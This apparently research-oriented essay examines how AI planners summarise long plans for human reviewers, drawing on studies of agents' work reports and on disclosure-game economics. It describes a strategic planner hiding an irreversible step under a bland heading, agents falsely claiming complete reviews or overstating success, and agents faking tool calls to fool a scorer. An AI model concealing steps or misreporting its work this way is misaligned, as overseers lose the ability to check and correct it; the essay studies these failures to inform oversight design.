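# Who chooses which details of an AI plan its reviewer sees

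## Layered plans and who can choose what the reviewer sees

AI agents are programs that use a language model to search files, run commands and send requests to other systems. Many of them now write a plan before they act, and a person, the reviewer, approves the plan, rejects it or asks for changes. The planner is the AI system that writes the plan, whether or not it also carries the plan out. When a plan is long, the reviewer usually judges a short version, which the planner usually writes too. The planner therefore chooses which details the reviewer reads. Auditors and code reviewers have long faced a similar problem, because they too start from a statement written by the party under review.

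Plan approval is now an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documents it for the coding agent Claude Code. The agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan. The software blocks edits to the source code until the user approves, except in sessions where the user can bypass permissions. The user can approve the plan and let the agent work under automated checks, approve it and inspect each edit by hand, or send the agent back to planning. Under the first option, the plan is the last thing most users read before the agent changes anything. According to *Plan Mode*, xAI's coding agent also drafts a plan for approval before it edits.

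### How a request becomes a tree of steps

Planners tend to build long plans from the top down. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) writes the procedure out for a system that assigns work to sub-agents in layers. Given a user's query $Q$, the system first chooses the sub-agents of the highest layer, $S_L = \pi_L(Q)$, where $\pi$ stands for the rule by which it chooses. It then moves down one layer at a time, and each choice depends on the query and on everything above:

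$$S_l = \pi_l(Q, S_{l+1}, \dots, S_L), \quad l = L-1, \dots, 1.$$

The planner writes a few broad lines, breaks each into smaller tasks, and stops when the tasks are concrete enough to carry out. Execution runs in the opposite direction, from the lowest layer up. The broad lines are the top level, which the reviewer sees first, and the lowest tasks are the leaf steps. A collapsed step hides its details behind a one-line description. Drill-down means opening collapsed steps level by level to read their details.

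The planner writes the broad line first, as a statement of intention, and later writes the leaf steps, which are what will actually happen. The procedure doesn't require the planner to correct the broad line if the steps depart from it, so the reviewer may see a broad line that doesn't match the steps.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reserves the word "hierarchical" for a genuine parent-child tree, in which the agent splits the task into subgoals and the subgoals into subtasks. It excludes a flat sequence with descriptive labels on its phases. The two can look identical on a screen that shows ten headings and hides the details. But a heading in a genuine tree at least guided the choice of the steps below it, while the planner may have added the headings in a labelled list after choosing the steps.

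A poor fit between a heading and its contents can change what an agent does, even when nobody intends to mislead. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 participants an assistant whose plans had up to three numbered levels (1, 1.1, 1.1.1). The first level gave the general instruction, and the lower levels gave the details. The assistant turned each first-level step into exactly one action. If a step contained two actions, one could be dropped, so the researchers counted such plans as low quality.

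Trees are attractive because they condense many steps into a few top-level lines. If every line splits into $b$ lines and the plan has $d$ levels, it has $b^d$ leaf steps, but the top level has only $b$ lines. With ten-way splits, the reviewer sees ten lines whether the plan has two levels and 100 leaf steps or three levels and 1,000, so each added level shrinks the share of the plan that the reviewer sees.

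People accept this because they have no time for the alternative. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* that an agent's activity can be too extensive and complex for users to follow, and that limited attention makes it hard to tell which decisions need checking. Even small decisions can matter. In one of their examples, an agent cleaning up after a session may delete saved data that the user wanted to keep. In another, an agent drops incomplete records, which changes the population that an analysis describes. Either step could fall under a heading such as "clean up" or "prepare the data".

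*Osprey* (2025), a framework for agents that help run particle accelerators, instead generates the complete plan before it calls any tool and shows operators every step. Operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything affects the machine. Nobody has to choose which steps to expand, but operators have to read them all, which is reasonable for a dozen steps and much less so for several hundred. A reviewer's reading budget is the number of leaf steps they have time to read in full. The question of who chooses the details arises whenever a plan has more leaf steps than that.

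### The open agency model

*The Open Agency Model*, published in 2023 by Eric Drexler of the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a well-known proposal in AI safety for separating planning from approval and execution. It offers an alternative to one powerful agent that forms its own goals, plans in private and acts. In an open agency, people supply goals as prompts, and generative models produce several plans. Other systems compare and criticize the plans, and task-specific agents carry out the chosen one in small steps, with monitoring that can lead to the plan being revised. Drexler has in mind large undertakings, such as building a factory or developing a drug, where human organizations already divide the work among planners, managers and auditors.

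The location of the plan matters to its reviewer. Drexler argues that a unitary agent's plan may be internal and opaque, whereas plan descriptions in an open agency are "externalized and interpretable" because one system must hand the plan to another as a document it can read. He qualifies this in a footnote, writing that plans are necessarily interpretable by the components that execute them and "(with caveats) may also be interpretable by humans".

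That caveat matters most when a plan is long. A program executing a 200-step plan reads every step, but a person with an hour to review it reads the top level and a handful of other steps. Most of the plan goes unread by the reviewer even though it is fully external.

Drexler also stresses that the model describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so one very capable AI model could in principle fill any or all of the roles. This makes the architecture flexible, but it also means that the evaluator may share the planner's errors or incentives even when a diagram shows planning and evaluation in separate boxes.

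Readers of *The Open Agency Model* raised two objections. One commenter argued that a written plan, whatever the architecture, is not sufficient evidence of its own honesty, and that engineers would also have to examine the model's internal activations while it produced the plan. The other objection was that choosing among proposals conveys little about what evaluators want. A proposal for an advanced task holds at least kilobytes of information, and evaluators need time to read each one. Even if they could choose among four billion proposals, their choice would convey only about 32 bits, or four bytes, of information about their preferences. The commenter concluded that repeated feedback on successive drafts would give the planner far more information than a single selection. By the same count, a reviewer who approves or rejects one plan conveys at most one bit, so the planner decides nearly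 everything else in an approved plan.

### What a reward for approval rewards

Drexler adds in a footnote that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. This is sound advice for a reviewer, but a planner that learns from this rule is rewarded for plans that read well, which can be because they are good or because the awkward parts are where the reviewer doesn't see them.

Suppose a planner earns 1 when the reviewer approves and 0 otherwise. Let $a(t)$ be the probability of approval after the reviewer has read the top level $t$. If the reviewer opens nothing further, the planner's expected reward is $a(t)$, and the leaf steps affect it only through what $t$ reveals about them. Suppose the same plan can be described in two ways. The first description includes the words "deletes the only backup" and is approved 60 percent of the time. The second puts that step under "retire old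 storage" and is approved 90 percent of the time. The numbers are invented, but the ordering is plausible. Training that favours approved plans will favour the second description, even though the steps and the harm are the same.

Training on approvals, or keeping whichever prompt produces the plans that users accept most often, is enough to cause this, even if the planner has no intention to deceive. Rewarding good outcomes instead of approvals would weaken the incentive, but only for harms that someone discovers and traces to the plan.

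Users reject plans often enough that a plan's wording can affect whether it is approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of its requests for permission to take a single action. These are the company's figures for its own product, and they do not show how many users rejected a plan because they spotted a flaw and how many because they had changed their minds about what they wanted. Still, they suggest that people read plans with some care.

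However, people who read a plan carefully can still misjudge it. In the study by He and colleagues, three of the six tasks started from a flawed plan, and some participants could edit the plan, supervise its execution or both. Their involvement helped repair some bad plans but made some good ones worse. It did not make their trust match the quality of the outcomes, and the researchers suspect that plausible-looking plans misled people into trusting an assistant that was wrong. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, so the rate of flawed plans is weak evidence about current systems. People's tendency to trust plausible plans is less likely to have changed, and newer models write at least as plausibly.

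*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), an exploratory study using planning problems in a formal language, found that explanations from the planner made people more accurate in judging its plans but hardly changed their trust. Refining the plan showed some potential to raise trust but did not make people more accurate. If that pattern holds up in larger studies, a planner trained on people's trust would learn to refine its plans and would get little reward for explaining them.

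Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for software engineers, shows how naturally the planner ends up describing its own plan's risks. The sample plan has three lines on the order of work and a risks section that names only one, a limit on how many requests per second another system accepts. The lesson advises engineers to ask the planner what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options it rejected. These questions are useful when the planner has overlooked something, because they make it look again, but a planner that is hiding something would also be the one answering them.

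### Mistaken planners and strategic planners

The value of any safeguard depends on whether the planner is fallible or strategic. A fallible planner makes mistakes without trying to hide them, so where they appear in the plan does not depend on which parts anyone will read. A strategic planner chooses what to write and where to put it so that the reviewer approves something they would otherwise reject.

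Let $E$ be the set of bad leaf steps and $R$ the set the reviewer reads. With a fallible planner, $E$ is statistically independent of $R$. If its errors are equally likely to fall anywhere, any 20 steps are as good a sample as any other 20, so the reviewer can read whichever are convenient. A strategic planner predicts $R$ and tries to put the bad steps outside it. This is easier if the reviewer always opens the first group, or the group with the most alarming heading.

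Real systems may fall between the two. A planner might start out fallible and train for a long time on reviewers' verdicts. Training reduces the errors in the parts reviewers read, but errors elsewhere go unpenalized and persist. After enough rounds, the remaining errors cluster in the unread parts of the plan, much as if someone had put them there, even though the planner never represented the reviewers' habits. How often today's agents misreport their own work is an empirical question, but a safeguard that works only against honest error needs some argument that the errors are still independent of which parts reviewers read.

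### Who can choose the details

The planner usually chooses which details the reviewer sees. It knows the plan best and can point out a difficult step that everyone else would have missed, but it is also the one that could gain from leaving details out. The reviewer can instead choose by drilling down into the plan. Reviewers have no motive to hide details, but they decide what to open based on headings that the planner wrote.

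An opposing AI could read the entire plan and earn its reward by pointing to a flaw. It can handle the length, but the reviewer then faces two AIs that disagree. Alternatively, a person, model or program other than the planner could write an independent summary of the full plan to serve as its top level. This prevents the planner from controlling the wording, provided that the summarizer does not share the planner's blind spots. Finally, the reviewer can do a spot-check, which means reading a randomly selected collapsed step in full. Because the selection ignores the plan's content, it will often miss a single bad step, but the planner cannot predict which steps will be selected.

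All of these depend on the plan not changing. If a planner can rewrite a leaf step after it learns which steps someone will open, it can usually hide problems no matter who chooses. A committed plan prevents this because the planner fixes every leaf step before anyone chooses what to open, and others can verify afterwards that nothing changed.

### A hospital moves its records

For example, a hospital might want to move its patient records to a new database. An AI system writes a plan with 200 leaf steps in 10 groups of 20. The top level has one line for each group, such as "map the old fields to the new ones", "copy the records" and "retire the old storage". The reviewer, who runs the hospital's information systems, has a reading budget of 20 leaf steps. That is a tenth of the plan, enough to read one whole group or two steps from each.

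Ten of the leaf steps are irreversible, and a bad one does damage of 100, for example by deleting the last copy of a set of scans. The other 190 are reversible, and a bad one does damage of 5, for example by swapping day and month in dates of birth, which the staff then restore from the old database. Good steps do no damage. The units are arbitrary, but Anthropic also takes reversibility into account when it grades harmful agent actions. Its scale runs from 0, for a fully reversible change to local files, through 7, for harm such as deleting rows from a database in live use, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Whether a step is irreversible depends on the hospital's systems, and the planner's one-line description may not show it.

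The fallible planner has made 4 mistakes at random places. Each has a 10 in 200 chance of falling on an irreversible step, so its expected damage is

$$0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 5 = 9.75,$$

and the four together come to 39 if nobody catches any of them. The average conceals a wide spread. In about 81 percent of cases all four mistakes fall on reversible steps and the total is 20. In the remaining 19 percent at least one falls on an irreversible step, and the damage is 115 or more.

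The strategic planner can place its one harmful step anywhere. If nothing prevents it, it will choose an irreversible step, with damage of 100, more than two and a half times the expected damage from the fallible planner's four mistakes. It will also put the step in the group and under the heading that the reviewer is least likely to open. If the reviewer knew which ten steps were irreversible and could reliably read them all, which would use half the reading budget, the strategic planner would have to choose a reversible step, with damage of 5.

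## What AI agents leave out of their own reports

How much harm a strategic planner could do at the hospital depends on how far its summary can depart from the detailed steps of the plan. Most of the 2026 evidence on this concerns reports that agents write after the work, rather than plans. Researchers compare an agent's final message with the log of its tool calls, which records the commands it ran and the files it opened or changed. As in plan approval, a system condenses its own long record for a person who won't read all of it. But the findings apply only partly to plans, because a planner writes the detailed steps as well as the summary, while an agent doesn't write the log of its tool calls.

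### Files that agents never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench to test whether agents truthfully describe how much of a job they did. They gave twelve models five file-review tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings, a release check on a payments service, the vetting of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on 519 documents. Each set of files fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models, so those agents did not skip files for lack of room. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. The prompts put no pressure on the agents to hide anything and asked them to report how they had scoped the review.

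To score coverage, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appear in no other file. They counted a file as "touched" if the agent received at least one of those lines through a tool, such as a search or a read command. Lines that reached a subagent, a helper to which the agent hands part of the job, also counted. Seeing only a file's name did not count, but the standard is still generous because a single line was enough.

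A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. It labelled an incomplete run an admission if the agent disclosed the gap, an omission if the agent did not mention it, and an explicit overclaim if the agent claimed to have fully read files it had never touched. Omissions and explicit overclaims both count as "misleading". The researchers also planted one to four defects in each set of files and recorded whether the agent reported them.

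| Outcome of the run | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 366 | n/a | 32.4% |
| Admission | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Omission | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Explicit overclaim | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of runs, and their reports were misleading in 80.4 percent of those runs. That rate ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full.

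Other reports were misleading even though they contained no false statements. On the release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had opened only 136 of them. A busy reader could easily assume it had read them all. By contrast, a Claude Opus 5 agent that had read 74 proofs line by line named 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its account.

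Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Unread evidence probably explains much of the difference. Across all runs, agents reported 83.2 percent of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8 percent of the rest. The comparison also pools tasks of unequal difficulty, so it does not measure the effect of the false claim itself. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where defects were hard to spot. However, readers of those reports knew not to rely on the reviews.

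These rates are not estimates for ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading after simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may distort comparisons between developers. The one-line standard, however, lowers the rates by missing a lot of shallow reading. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8 percent read less than half of the lines. The judge model gave the same verdict in all eight repeats for 91.1 percent of the incomplete runs, but those verdicts could still be wrong.

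### What delegation changed

An obvious way to leave fewer files unread is to have more agents read them. Smyth and colleagues did another 1,200 runs with six of the models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the rest. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9 to 97.3 percent, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9 to 69.6 percent. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600.

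However, agents that used subagents were less likely to disclose the gaps that remained. Reports were misleading in 80.7 percent of incomplete reviews without subagents and 93.8 percent with them. The Claude models account for the increase, since the GPT models were already near 100 percent. Across all runs, the share of misleading reports still fell from 46 to 30.5 percent with subagents, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

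The rise among incomplete reviews is hard to interpret. Delegation may have completed many of the reviews whose gaps an agent working alone would have noticed and admitted. An agent writing from its subagents' reports may also not know what they skipped. A planner that summarizes a tree of steps from the bottom up, one level at a time, would have the same problem, because each summary can include only the steps that the level below it kept.

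### One action in eleven

OverclaimBench measures one kind of statement on tasks that researchers built. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, took a broader sample: 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Let $L$ be the log of actions in a session and $M$ the set of logged actions that at least one claim in the agent's final report refers to. Omission is the share of actions left over:

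$$\text{Omission} = 1 - \frac{|M|}{|L|}.$$

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, omission averaged 0.906, so the reports mentioned about one action in eleven.

Most of this omission is due to brevity. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match at most one action, so even "updated every handler" counts as covering a single edit. Four claims about 59 actions therefore give an omission of at least $1 - 4/59$, or 0.93, however honest the agent is. By the same measure, the hospital's top level, with ten lines for 200 leaf steps, has an omission of at least 0.95.

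A reviewer cares more about which steps a report omits than about how many, but the study has only indirect evidence on which ones are omitted. The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines that the agent had written, after adjustment for the length of the session and the report. That difference is too small for a developer to have identified those sessions by looking for reports that lacked detail.

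Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log. The model scored 0.20 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and invented items. The score was about the same whether or not the agent had kept to its plan.

### Reports that drift toward the plan

The same study is one of the few to set an agent's stated plan beside its report. The researchers translated the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ into sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and executing. They then used the longest common subsequence, LCS, which is the length of the longest series of items that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is the share of the plan that the log fails to reproduce:

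$$\text{Div}(P,L) = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}.$$

Repair compares how well the report fits inside the plan with how well it fits inside the log:

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}.$$

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice but never runs the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in order, so divergence is 1/3. Both claims in the report match the plan but only one matches the log, so repair is $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. A positive repair value means the report resembles the plan more than the work.

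Median repair was zero across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled that plan. Repair rose by 0.77 for each full unit of divergence, and this slope barely changed when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences.

Part of that slope follows from the definitions. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any part of the report that fits the plan also fits the log, and repair cannot be positive. Positive repair in other sessions still reflects real mismatches between report and log, but the slope overstates how much agents change their reporting habits when they depart from the plan. Pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session would show how much of the slope would arise by chance.

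The researchers also tried to measure how many claims the log supported, but the measurement failed validation. They used a language model to judge claims that simple matching rules could not classify. In a hand check of 99 verdicts, the model had marked 67 percent of the claims as supported, compared with 36 percent for the human coder. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.185 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model accepted claims of work that the log did not show, including one agent's report that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3 percent of claims were unsupported.

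### False claims in everyday sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated by hand 435 reports from SWE-chat, the public collection of coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24 percent). A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than they established. Claims that the records could not settle did not count, and the lack of a test was not enough by itself to make a claim unfaithful. One researcher made the annotations and another checked them. The developers in SWE-chat had opted into logging and worked in public repositories, so the rate may differ inside companies.

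The researchers sorted 339 such claims into eleven kinds. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then conceded. Of these claims, 69.3 percent overstated how successful the task had been. The rest mainly misreported observations, credited real evidence to the wrong thing or gave faulty technical explanations. Most often, an agent declared a job complete when a required part was missing. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository and the pull request the user cared about had not changed. Another reported that production was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version.

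In both cases the tests and the health check were real, but the agent drew the wrong conclusion from them. A reviewer who confirmed that they had happened would therefore have been reassured. Resolving a disputed claim took users 4.3 more messages on average, and agents 12.71 more minutes of recorded working time.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 research papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. An automatic check that a number occurs somewhere in the files accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed numbers. Checking that a detail from a plan's top level also appears somewhere in the lower levels would be similarly weak, because the detail may belong to another step.

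The original records are often enough to catch such errors. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on the model GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim with the log. It found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims in their sample, while simply asking the same model to look for them found 60 percent. The researchers warn that their own annotations may share errors with the detector, which would inflate its score.

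### Failures that users notice

Users' complaints show which failures people catch themselves. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent handled a delegated task in a way the user had not expected. They sorted 6,623 such cases into MANDATE, a taxonomy of 23 categories. In 10.3 percent of the cases, the agent reported actions it had not taken, and in 11.5 percent it departed from an expected course, such as an approved plan.

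These shares do not measure how often the failures happen. In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users each read scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced each failure. A category's rank on Reddit had almost no correlation with the share of users who had experienced it. Participants also expected more severe failures to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61 across the 23 categories), and misreported actions were among the severe, hard-to-notice failures. If the participants are right, complaints undercount the omissions that matter most to a reviewer.

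### What developers report about their own models

Developers now also track false completion claims in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores such claims in its Claude 5 cards and acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding traffic.

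According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model is the company's most aligned to date on an automated behavioural audit. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reads the card for the preceding Opus model as showing a marked improvement in honesty during agentic work. A model can improve on its developer's own tests and still mislead often on others. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate of the twelve models in OverclaimBench, but it still misled in 59 percent of its incomplete runs.

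### Compression, training and intent

An agent can leave out a detail because a short report has no room for it, because training rewarded reports that looked successful, or because it is trying to hide the detail from the reader. These causes need different remedies, but the available data only partly distinguish them.

The need to be brief is enough to explain why a four-claim report leaves out most of 59 actions, but not why an agent that opened one proof reported reading 240, since the truth would have taken no more words. The 409 explicit overclaims in OverclaimBench therefore need another explanation. It is less clear whether the 213 omissions do. The agents were asked to describe their scope, and the admissions show that one sentence is enough to disclose a gap, but some agents may have treated the unread files as unimportant.

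If training rewards apparent success, an agent's errors should tend to make its work look better than it was. Overstated success dominates the claims that Yang and colleagues classified, but users had challenged those claims, and users have little reason to challenge an agent for claiming too little. OverclaimBench has no category for an agent that understates its coverage, so it cannot show whether errors lean one way. More direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete runs. Either the remedy did not extend to long reviews or something else contributes to the misleading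 reports.

False accounts can also come from misreading. When Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single flawed proof, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and then certified the proof. The researchers suggest that the model recognized a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page. A planner could make the same mistake in the top level of a plan, describing what a database step normally does when the detailed step beneath it does something else.

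OverclaimBench is designed to avoid judging intent. A false claim of full coverage contradicts records in the agent's own context, but this does not show that the agent consulted them. Stronger evidence of deliberate concealment comes from a July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts had tried out ways of tampering with them, adapting the record to its expected reader as a strategic planner would.

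An experiment could look for the same adaptation in ordinary work by telling some agents that the reader will open the log and others that the reader will see only the report. If the agents shifted their false claims to whatever the reader was not going to check, the agents would count as strategic. None of these measurements varied what agents were told about the reader, so they don't show whether an agent has learned to sound successful or hides things on purpose.

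There is even less evidence about plans. None of MANDATE's 23 categories describes a plan whose short version hides one of its steps, though users could hardly complain about a step they never saw. Whether agents carry out the plans they declare is a separate question with its own tests. OverclaimBench's method would suit plans well. Researchers could put a known irreversible step among the leaf steps, have the planner write the top level, and count how often that step appears there in words a reviewer would recognize.

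## When silence about a detail gives it away: disclosure games

A reviewer can sometimes learn about a step from its absence at the top level of a plan. When a job applicant names her degree but not her grade, an employer can guess that the grade was poor. Economists study such inferences in disclosure games, in which a sender holds private information and decides how much of it to show a receiver, who then acts. In plan approval, the planner is the sender and the reviewer is the receiver.

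Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed such a game in 1981. Both found that a sender who may withhold facts but may not lie ends up revealing everything, including the bad news, if the receiver assumes the worst about anything withheld. Economists call this unraveling. If it held for plans, a reviewer could trust a short top level, because leaving out a harmful step would reveal it.

### How silence unravels

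*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) sets out the game in its standard form. The sender has a type $\theta$, such as the quality of a product, and its message can be any set of types that contains the true one. The message $\{\theta\}$ reveals the type exactly, "at least 50" reveals partial information about it, and the set of all types reveals nothing. The receiver sees the message, updates its beliefs and acts. The sender cannot promise in advance what it will disclose, so it picks whichever true message serves it best.

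Suppose the planner at the hospital knows what share of the records the staff could restore if the move failed. The share is 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, each equally likely. The planner can state the figure or say nothing. The reviewer gives the plan a score equal to the share they expect, and the planner wants a high score.

1. If planners never state the figure, silence earns the average of all five values, which is 50. Planners at 75 and 100 would do better by speaking.
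2. Once they speak, silence can only mean 0, 25 or 50, and it earns 25. The planner at 50 now gains by speaking.
3. That leaves 0 and 25, with an average of 12.5, so the planner at 25 speaks too.
4. Only the planner at 0 is still silent, and silence earns 0.

These are steps in the reviewer's reasoning, so a reviewer who follows them will score the very first silence at 0. The argument does not depend on the five numbers. Let $S$ be the set of values at which planners stay silent. If $S$ contains more than one value, its highest value exceeds its average:

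$$\max S > E[v \mid v \in S].$$

The planner with the highest value in $S$ would therefore gain by speaking. Vague statements unravel in the same way. A planner at 75 or 100 would rather state its exact figure than say "at least 50", so the reviewer reads "at least 50" as 50.

The argument uses all of these assumptions:

- The sender cannot lie, and it can prove any true statement.
- Proving a statement costs nothing, and there is room for every statement.
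- The sender knows the value, and the receiver knows that it does.
- The sender always wants the receiver to believe in a higher value, and the receiver knows this.
- Any improvement in the receiver's belief, however small, improves what the sender gets.
- There is a worst possible value.
- The receiver draws the right conclusion from silence, and the sender expects this.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) shows why there has to be a worst possible value for silence to give a detail away. If the possible damage has no upper limit, then whatever damage the reviewer infers from silence, some planners have something worse to hide and prefer to stay silent. Ali and colleagues study senders who gain nothing from revealing their exact type. A buyer who proves to a monopolist what a product is worth to her will be asked to pay exactly that. Similarly,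 a planner that proves a job needs 40 hours of computing time may get 40 hours and no slack.

### Silence that may mean ignorance

Unraveling fails when the reviewer isn't sure that the planner has the answer. Hummel and colleagues describe a firm whose investors don't know whether it has any news about a product in development. A manager with good news announces it, but one with bad news says nothing, and investors can't tell him from a manager who has no news. Dye introduced this kind of uncertainty in 1985, and Jung and Kwon developed it in 1988.

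Let the value $v$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let $q$ be the probability that the sender knows it. An uninformed sender has to stay silent. An informed sender speaks if the value is above some cutoff $c$ and otherwise stays silent. Silence therefore comes from uninformed senders, who have weight $1-q$ and an average value of 1/2, and from informed senders with low values, who have weight $qc$ and an average value of $c/2$. After silence, the receiver's estimate is

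$$E[v \mid \text{silence}] = \frac{(1-q)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + qc\cdot\frac{c}{2}}{(1-q) + qc}.$$

A sender whose value is exactly $c$ must do equally well by speaking, which earns $c$, and by staying silent. Setting the estimate equal to $c$ gives $qc^2 + 2(1-q)c - (1-q) = 0$, and the positive solution is

$$c = \frac{\sqrt{1-q} - (1-q)}{q}.$$

| Chance that the sender knows the value | Informed senders hide values below | Share of silences that are deliberate |
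|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

At $q = 0.75$ the cutoff is 1/3. Half of the silences come from informed senders, whose hidden values average 1/6, and the other half from uninformed senders, whose values average 1/2. The receiver can't tell the two groups apart and estimates 1/3 for both. This estimate is twice the informed senders' average and a third below the uninformed senders' average.

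A strategic planner can get the same cover because planners sometimes don't know the details they leave out. Suppose the top level of the hospital's plan doesn't mention whether the old storage holds the only copy of some scans. The planner may have found out that it does and kept quiet, or may never have looked. Agents in OverclaimBench left files unopened in about two thirds of their runs, so not having looked is a believable explanation. As planners become more thorough, $q$ rises and silence becomes more suspicious. But even when planners know the answer 99 percent of the time, the worst 9 percent of values stay hidden. Every informed sender in this model is strategic. If some senders instead reported whatever they knew, silence would look more innocent and the strategic ones could hide more.

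Jiang (2019) notes in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* that unraveling fails in several such models because the amount of evidence is uncertain and senders cannot prove that they lack it. A complete log of the agent's tool calls would supply some of that proof. If the agent never opened the old storage, the reviewer can send it back to look. If it listed every file there, its claim of ignorance is less plausible, though it may still have misread what it saw.

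However, a planner that has to report what it finds may prefer not to find out. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) analyses a sender who chooses in private what to learn. If the sender can prove some good news, the receiver learns everything the sender discovered, but the sender still influences the decision by choosing what not to learn.

For example, suppose the hospital's backup works with probability one half, and the reviewer approves the plan if they are at least 80 percent sure that it works. With a complete test, half of such plans would win approval. A weaker test always passes a working backup but also passes a broken one a quarter of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the backup works to

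$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25} = 0.8,$$

which is just enough. Now 62.5 percent of plans win approval, and one in five of those has a broken backup, although the planner reported every result truthfully. Escudé finds that the best arrangement for the receiver makes only conclusive good news credible. A planner that gets no credit for an 80 percent assurance has no reason to choose the weaker test.

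A planner's incentives also affect what it withholds. In one model by Hummel and colleagues, a manager who cares only about the share price withholds extremely bad news and discloses moderately bad news, while a manager whose interests are closer to those of investors does the reverse. Hummel and colleagues leave this prediction for others to test on company data. If it also holds for AI plans, rewarding a planner for outcomes as well as approvals could lead it to disclose irreversible steps but leave smaller defects out of the plan's top level.

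### Room for only three facts

Even a planner that knows everything cannot fit 200 steps into ten lines. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model with lower lifetime costs than some competing models. Every figure may be correct, but the customer should still wonder about the models left off the chart.

Suppose a seller has $n$ facts about a product and can report only $k$ of them. Each fact has a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the buyer cares about the total. The seller reports the $k$ highest values. A buyer who knows this can infer that every hidden value is below the lowest reported one, $m$, and expects the hidden values to average $m/2$. If the seller reports three of ten facts and the lowest of the three values is 0.8, the buyer expects the other seven to average 0.4.

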